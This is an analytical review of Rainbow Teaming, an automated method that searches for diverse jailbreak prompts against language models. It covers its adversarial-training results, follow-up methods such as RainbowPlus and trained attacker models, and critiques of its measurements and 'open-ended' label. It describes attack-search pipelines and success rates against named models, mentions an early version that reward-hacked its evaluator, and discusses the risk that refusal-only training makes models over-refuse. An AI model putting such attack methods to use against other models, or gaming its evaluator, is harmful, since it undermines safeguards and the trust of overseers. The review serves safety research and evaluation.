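|---|---|---|
| Success of held-out prompts, GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success of held-out prompts, Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench, Llama Guard | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |
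| Success of a fresh search, GPT-4 | 92% | 39% |

With 300 test prompts, 0.3% is one successful prompt and 0.7% is two. The model lost very little of its general ability. Its scores from reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer, rose slightly for safety and fell slightly for helpfulness. Samvelyan and colleagues blame the drop in helpfulness on training the model only on adversarial prompts and expect that adding ordinary ones would reverse it.

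The PAIR result suggests that the model learned more than to recognise Rainbow Teaming's prompts, since PAIR uses a different search procedure, but the evidence is thin. The 14% appears to be the 14 successful prompts from the earlier comparison divided by 100 behaviours, and those prompts covered only 11 behaviours. By the benchmark's own classifier, this version of PAIR succeeded only once before the training, so there was almost nothing for the training to prevent.

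The paper also doesn't compare the model with one trained on 1,200 adversarial prompts from another source, such as human testers or a search that ignores variety. The experiment therefore shows that training on these prompts made the model safer, but not that their diversity was the reason.

### Why 0.3% and 39% answer different questions

The trained model had not seen the held-out prompts, but they came from the same Mutator, twenty categories and handwritten examples as the training prompts. The search had also selected them for their effect on the model before training. The 0.3% therefore measures how often old attacks similar to the training prompts still work.

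To get the 39% figure, Samvelyan and colleagues started the search again with the trained model as the Target. The program had another 2,000 iterations to find prompts that still worked and build on them. The 39% is the share of the 100 cells that a persistent attacker can still fill with a working prompt.

A little arithmetic shows how both numbers can be true. If each new candidate has a chance r of working, and a cell gets k independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

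1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

At the lower estimate of the batch size, a run makes about 320 attempts per cell. If only 0.15% of those attempts worked, the search would still fill 38% of the cells. This is only an illustration, because the attempts are neither independent nor evenly spread, but it shows how a model can refuse nearly every attack and still be broken by someone who keeps trying.

The fall from 92% to 39% is the more informative result for a model that faces attackers who adapt. It is a large improvement from 1,200 training examples, but the method that produced those examples still succeeds in about two in five cells of the grid. An attacker using styles outside the grid might succeed more often.

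Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and training to lower the attack success rate again, and their project page describes this as a path to automated improvement. But they tested only one round. The rate might keep falling, or it might level off as the search finds kinds of attack that the earlier refusals don't cover.

They also did not test whether the trained model refuses more harmless requests. Every example in the training set ended in a refusal, and a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% on all the attack tests. The mathematics and exam scores rule out a model that extreme. The helpfulness score is also somewhat reassuring, but it comes from ordinary requests, which look little like the attacks. The model could answer those normally and still refuse a novelist who wants dialogue for a con artist, or someone who asks in slang about a drug's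 side effects. A direct test would put harmless questions into the same ten attack styles and count the refusals before and after training.

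## How have others used and improved the method, and what are its limits?

During Llama 3's development, Meta used Rainbow Teaming to "evaluate and enhance" the models' safety, Samvelyan writes in the thesis. Meta has built these models into Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger.

Meta's safety training for Llama 3 relied mainly on examples that people had written for outside data vendors. Meta also added adversarial prompts from several automatic techniques, including Rainbow Teaming. It gave no figures for how many prompts came from Rainbow Teaming or how much they helped.

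There is less evidence for the "evaluate" part of Samvelyan's claim. Meta measured Llama 3's safety with its own benchmarks of human-written prompts, and the automated tool it described for its red team resembled PAIR. Samvelyan may mean only the attacks on Llama 3-Instruct 8B in the Rainbow Teaming paper. Those attacks succeeded in about 92% of cells, but Meta may not yet have trained that version on Rainbow Teaming prompts, so the result is weak evidence of whether that training helps.

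Meta also added borderline prompts, which the paper's training experiment left out. These are harmless questions that sound like harmful ones, and Meta trained the model to answer them helpfully. Without such examples, a model can learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Meta found it harder to balance safety and helpfulness in smaller models, which needed a larger share of safety data to become as safe as bigger ones.

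### Storing more than one prompt per cell

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge four limits. Someone has to choose the categories in advance, the size of the grid caps the number of prompts, and a run takes a lot of computing power. The search is also unlikely to find a prompt that elicits one specific harm, such as a fake news article about a particular person.

Two follow-ups from 2024 kept the basic design and changed the search's memory and scoring. Ruby Teaming gives the grid a third dimension, a memory of earlier successful attacks. Ferret scores candidate prompts and ranks them by how effective they are. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, object that both still keep a small, fixed archive. Their own method, also called RainbowPlus, takes up a suggestion from the original paper and stores many prompts in each cell. One iteration works like this:

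1. The program draws a parent from all the stored prompts and picks a destination cell, giving every cell the same chance.
2. The Mutator writes 20 new prompts for that cell.
3. A similarity filter removes near-copies.
4. The Target answers the remaining prompts, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 estimates the probability that each answer is unsafe.
5. Every prompt that scores above 0.6 goes into the cell. The program never throws out a stored prompt to make room.

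Over 1,000 iterations, the Mutator generates about 20,000 candidate prompts. Against Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, the search kept 10,418 of them, compared with 100 for the original design. Dang and colleagues measured variety only after picking one prompt per cell, and the two methods then scored about the same. This measurement doesn't show whether the other ten thousand or so prompts use new tricks or repeat old ones.

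RainbowPlus also drops the Judge's comparisons, and Dang and colleagues prove that this saves work. Suppose each of N cells starts with one prompt and has to gain M more. If every new prompt must beat all the prompts already in its cell, the number of comparisons is

N × (1 + 2 + … + M) = N × M(M + 1)/2.

Scoring each new prompt once takes N × M evaluations. For 100 cells and ten new prompts per cell, that is 1,000 scores instead of 5,500 comparisons. However, the 5,500 figure assumes a hypothetical version of Rainbow Teaming that stores many prompts per cell. The actual method compares each new prompt only with the one already stored in its cell.

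RainbowPlus finished sooner than a reimplementation of Rainbow Teaming on two target models and later on the other two, although it handled far more candidates. It ran on a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre chip, so a small research group can afford this kind of search.

Dropping the Judge risks the reward hacking that Samvelyan and colleagues saw when they selected prompts by Llama Guard score. RainbowPlus selects prompts with one version of Llama Guard 3 and measures success with a larger one, so the two may well make the same mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them, including Samvelyan's account of how an early version of Rainbow Teaming fooled the reward model evaluating it.

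### Aiming at particular requests

Dang and colleagues tested whether the search can target specific harms by running RainbowPlus on HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests. They ran one iteration with ten rewrites for each request, and counted the attack as a success if any rewrite drew an unsafe answer. The strongest competing method was AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack program that builds its own collection of strategies.

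| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 9.3% | 36.3% | 79.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 53.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | not given | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | not given | 20.5% | 6.0% |
| Average over all 12 targets | not given | 77.2% | 81.1% |

RainbowPlus also took about an hour and a half on average, compared with 13.5 hours for AutoDAN-Turbo. But its lead in the average comes almost entirely from Llama 2; over the other eleven models, RainbowPlus averages 81.3% and AutoDAN-Turbo 80.9%. For the open models, Dang and colleagues took the figures for rival methods from earlier papers instead of running those attacks themselves, so the evaluators may differ.

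A bigger problem is that a rewritten prompt can ask for something different from the original request. The Mutator is instructed to turn the input into a new harmful question that fits an assigned risk category and attack style. If a request for disinformation becomes a question about fraud and the model answers it, the model has failed, but it hasn't produced the disinformation originally requested. The 79% therefore doesn't show that RainbowPlus can reliably obtain a particular harmful answer. To show that, the evaluator would have to check each answer against the original request, as JailbreakBench's classifier does.

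### Training attackers instead of collecting prompts

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, keep a grid of risk categories and attack styles but use it to train language models as attackers. In the usual version of such training, the attacker writes a prompt x, the target gives an answer y, and the training tries to make the average of

r(x, y) − λD

as large as possible. Here r is a classifier's score for how harmful the answer is, and D measures how far the attacker has moved from the model it started as. The number λ sets how heavily that movement counts against it. An attacker trained this way tends to settle on a few prompts that work, the same trouble that Samvelyan and colleagues found in earlier automated red teaming.

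Wang and colleagues add a reward for producing the category and style the attacker was asked for, train several specialised attackers instead of one, and store training examples in a MAP-Elites grid so that common kinds of attack don't crowd out rare ones. They place each prompt in the grid by its actual category and style. This addresses a weakness of Rainbow Teaming, which files a prompt under the labels the Mutator was told to aim for.

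Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% improvement in coverage, the share of cells filled, and a 25.97% improvement in QD-Score, the total quality of the solutions across the grid. Both figures are relative to other ways of training an attacker, such as the reinforcement-learning algorithm REINFORCE, so they don't establish an advantage over Rainbow Teaming. Wang and colleagues present the two approaches as complementary and suggest using Rainbow Teaming's prompts as starting material. A trained attacker can write new prompts quickly, but it requires the training step that Rainbow Teaming was designed to avoid.

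### What a grid of single messages leaves out

RainbowPlus and the trained attackers still require developers to choose categories in advance, which Dang and colleagues list as a weakness of RainbowPlus. If the categories cover only fraud and self-harm, the search has no cell for bad medical advice and will not reveal that the model gives it. Developers can add categories only for risks they have already thought of.

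T-MAP, from 2026, extends the grid to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Tools add new weaknesses. For example, Meta's red team found several attacks on Llama 3 that worked only through them. Incremental speciation, also from 2026, drops the grid. In evolutionary computing, speciation means grouping similar solutions so that they compete mainly with one another, which preserves variety without a fixed table of labels.

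Rainbow Teaming also tests only single messages, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study based on interviews with researchers in the field, found that most red-teaming studies do the same, although the interviewees thought that good testing should cover longer conversations. Meta's red team for Llama 3 found that conversations over several messages mostly led to more harmful answers, for example when a user began with a mild request and escalated step by step. A model that resists every prompt in a Rainbow Teaming archive could therefore still give harmful answers in a longer conversation.

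### Why did a rebuilt version do so much worse?

Because Samvelyan and colleagues withheld the Mutator's instructions, anyone who rebuilds the method has to write new ones. Dang and colleagues did so to create a baseline to compare with RainbowPlus. They started the search from each of six public datasets of harmful questions, and the table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six. The RainbowPlus figures are for the variant that keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell.

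| Target | Rebuilt Rainbow Teaming | RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36–47% | 82–90% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3–14% | 66–91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29–32% | 90–94% |
| Ministral 8B | 54–64% | 96–97% |

The original paper reported at least 90% on every model it tested. The gap looks damaging until one compares the two set-ups.

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
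| Judge | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | the Target itself |
| Iterations | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Candidates per iteration | 16 or 32 | 1 |
| Starting prompts | written from scratch | taken from existing datasets |
| Success measured by | GPT-4 and Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 |

None of the four targets was in the original paper's main experiment either, so the results from the rebuilt version don't refute the 2024 figures. But they show that how well the method works depends heavily on its components.

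The number of candidates could account for much of the gap. Dang and colleagues describe the standard method as producing one candidate per iteration, which gives the rebuilt search about ten attempts per cell. The original had at least 320. If each attempt independently had a 0.8% chance of working, ten attempts would fill about 8% of the cells (1 − 0.992¹⁰) and 320 would fill about 92%, even with equally good prompts.

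Real attempts aren't independent, but RainbowPlus offers some support for this explanation. It makes about 200 attempts per cell, and its results are much closer to the original's. In a separate test on Llama 2, Dang and colleagues cut RainbowPlus to one candidate per iteration, and the number of prompts it stored in 50 iterations fell from 120 to 14.

It is also fairer to compare the two methods at equal numbers of candidates. On one of the datasets, RainbowPlus reached 80% against Ministral after 50 iterations and about 1,000 candidates, while the rebuilt search ended at 64% after about as many candidates. This gap is much smaller than the final one of 97% to 64%, but it still overstates RainbowPlus's advantage, because each iteration targets one cell and 50 iterations can reach at most half of the grid.

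Dang and colleagues used the Target as the Judge to save memory on their one chip, which may also have hurt their results. A model that is bad at comparing harmful answers, or tends to refuse to compare them, will leave weak prompts in the archive. This might help explain the very low figures for Gemma.

A misprint could have contributed too. Dang and colleagues reprint the original formula for choosing the destination cell, without the minus sign it almost certainly needs. If their program followed the formula as printed, the rebuilt search aimed most of its attempts at cells that already had effective prompts. It isn't clear from the pseudocode alone whether the program did so.

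On one dataset, the rebuilt search succeeded against Gemma in under 3% of cases, while RainbowPlus reached 89% from the same starting prompts. A developer who had run only the weaker search could have concluded that Gemma was nearly immune. A low success rate is therefore little evidence that a model is safe unless the search is known to be effective.

Nobody has yet published a repeat of the 2024 experiment with the same models, budget and instructions, and outsiders can't run one while the instructions remain private. The case for keeping them private has weakened, because Dang and colleagues printed their own Mutator instructions in full and released their code, so a person who wants to misuse such a search no longer needs the originals.

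### Is the search open-ended?

The original paper's full title describes the method as "open-ended generation", and the paper cites Hughes and colleagues (2024) for the term. Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel co-wrote both papers. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer would find what it produces both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item number T after seeing the first t items. The two conditions are:

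- **Novelty:** for every t and every T after it, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops watching will find later items ever harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next.

Random noise fails the second condition, because watching more of it doesn't help. A machine that repeats itself fails the first.

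Samvelyan and colleagues defend the label by pointing out that the Judge kept replacing prompts after the grid was full, which they take as a sign that the prompts were still improving.

That is a reasonable argument that the search has no built-in stopping point, but the definition requires more. The search could keep replacing one rewording of a trick with another in the same cell indefinitely. The archive would keep changing, but an observer who had seen the first hundred versions could easily predict the rest. The reported count of replacements doesn't show whether the new prompts contained new ideas.

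The search can still find new attack strategies on a small grid, partly because prompts can build on one another as they move between cells. The Mutator probably limits the search more than the grid's size does, since the same model works from the same examples throughout the run and does not learn from its successes.

Dang and colleagues found some related evidence for RainbowPlus when they plotted its prompts on a map that places similar texts close together. The prompts formed a compact cluster after 50 iterations and spread over a much wider area after 1,000. But the archive also held many more prompts by then, and a larger sample usually covers a wider area.

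A direct test of open-endedness would require fairly few resources. Researchers could save every prompt from a long run, train a model to predict prompts from the early part, and check whether its errors keep growing on later ones. They could then give it more of the history and see whether the errors shrink. Until someone does this, "open-ended" describes what Samvelyan and colleagues hope for more than what they have measured. The name would be easier to defend if the search could invent its own categories, which they suggest as future work.
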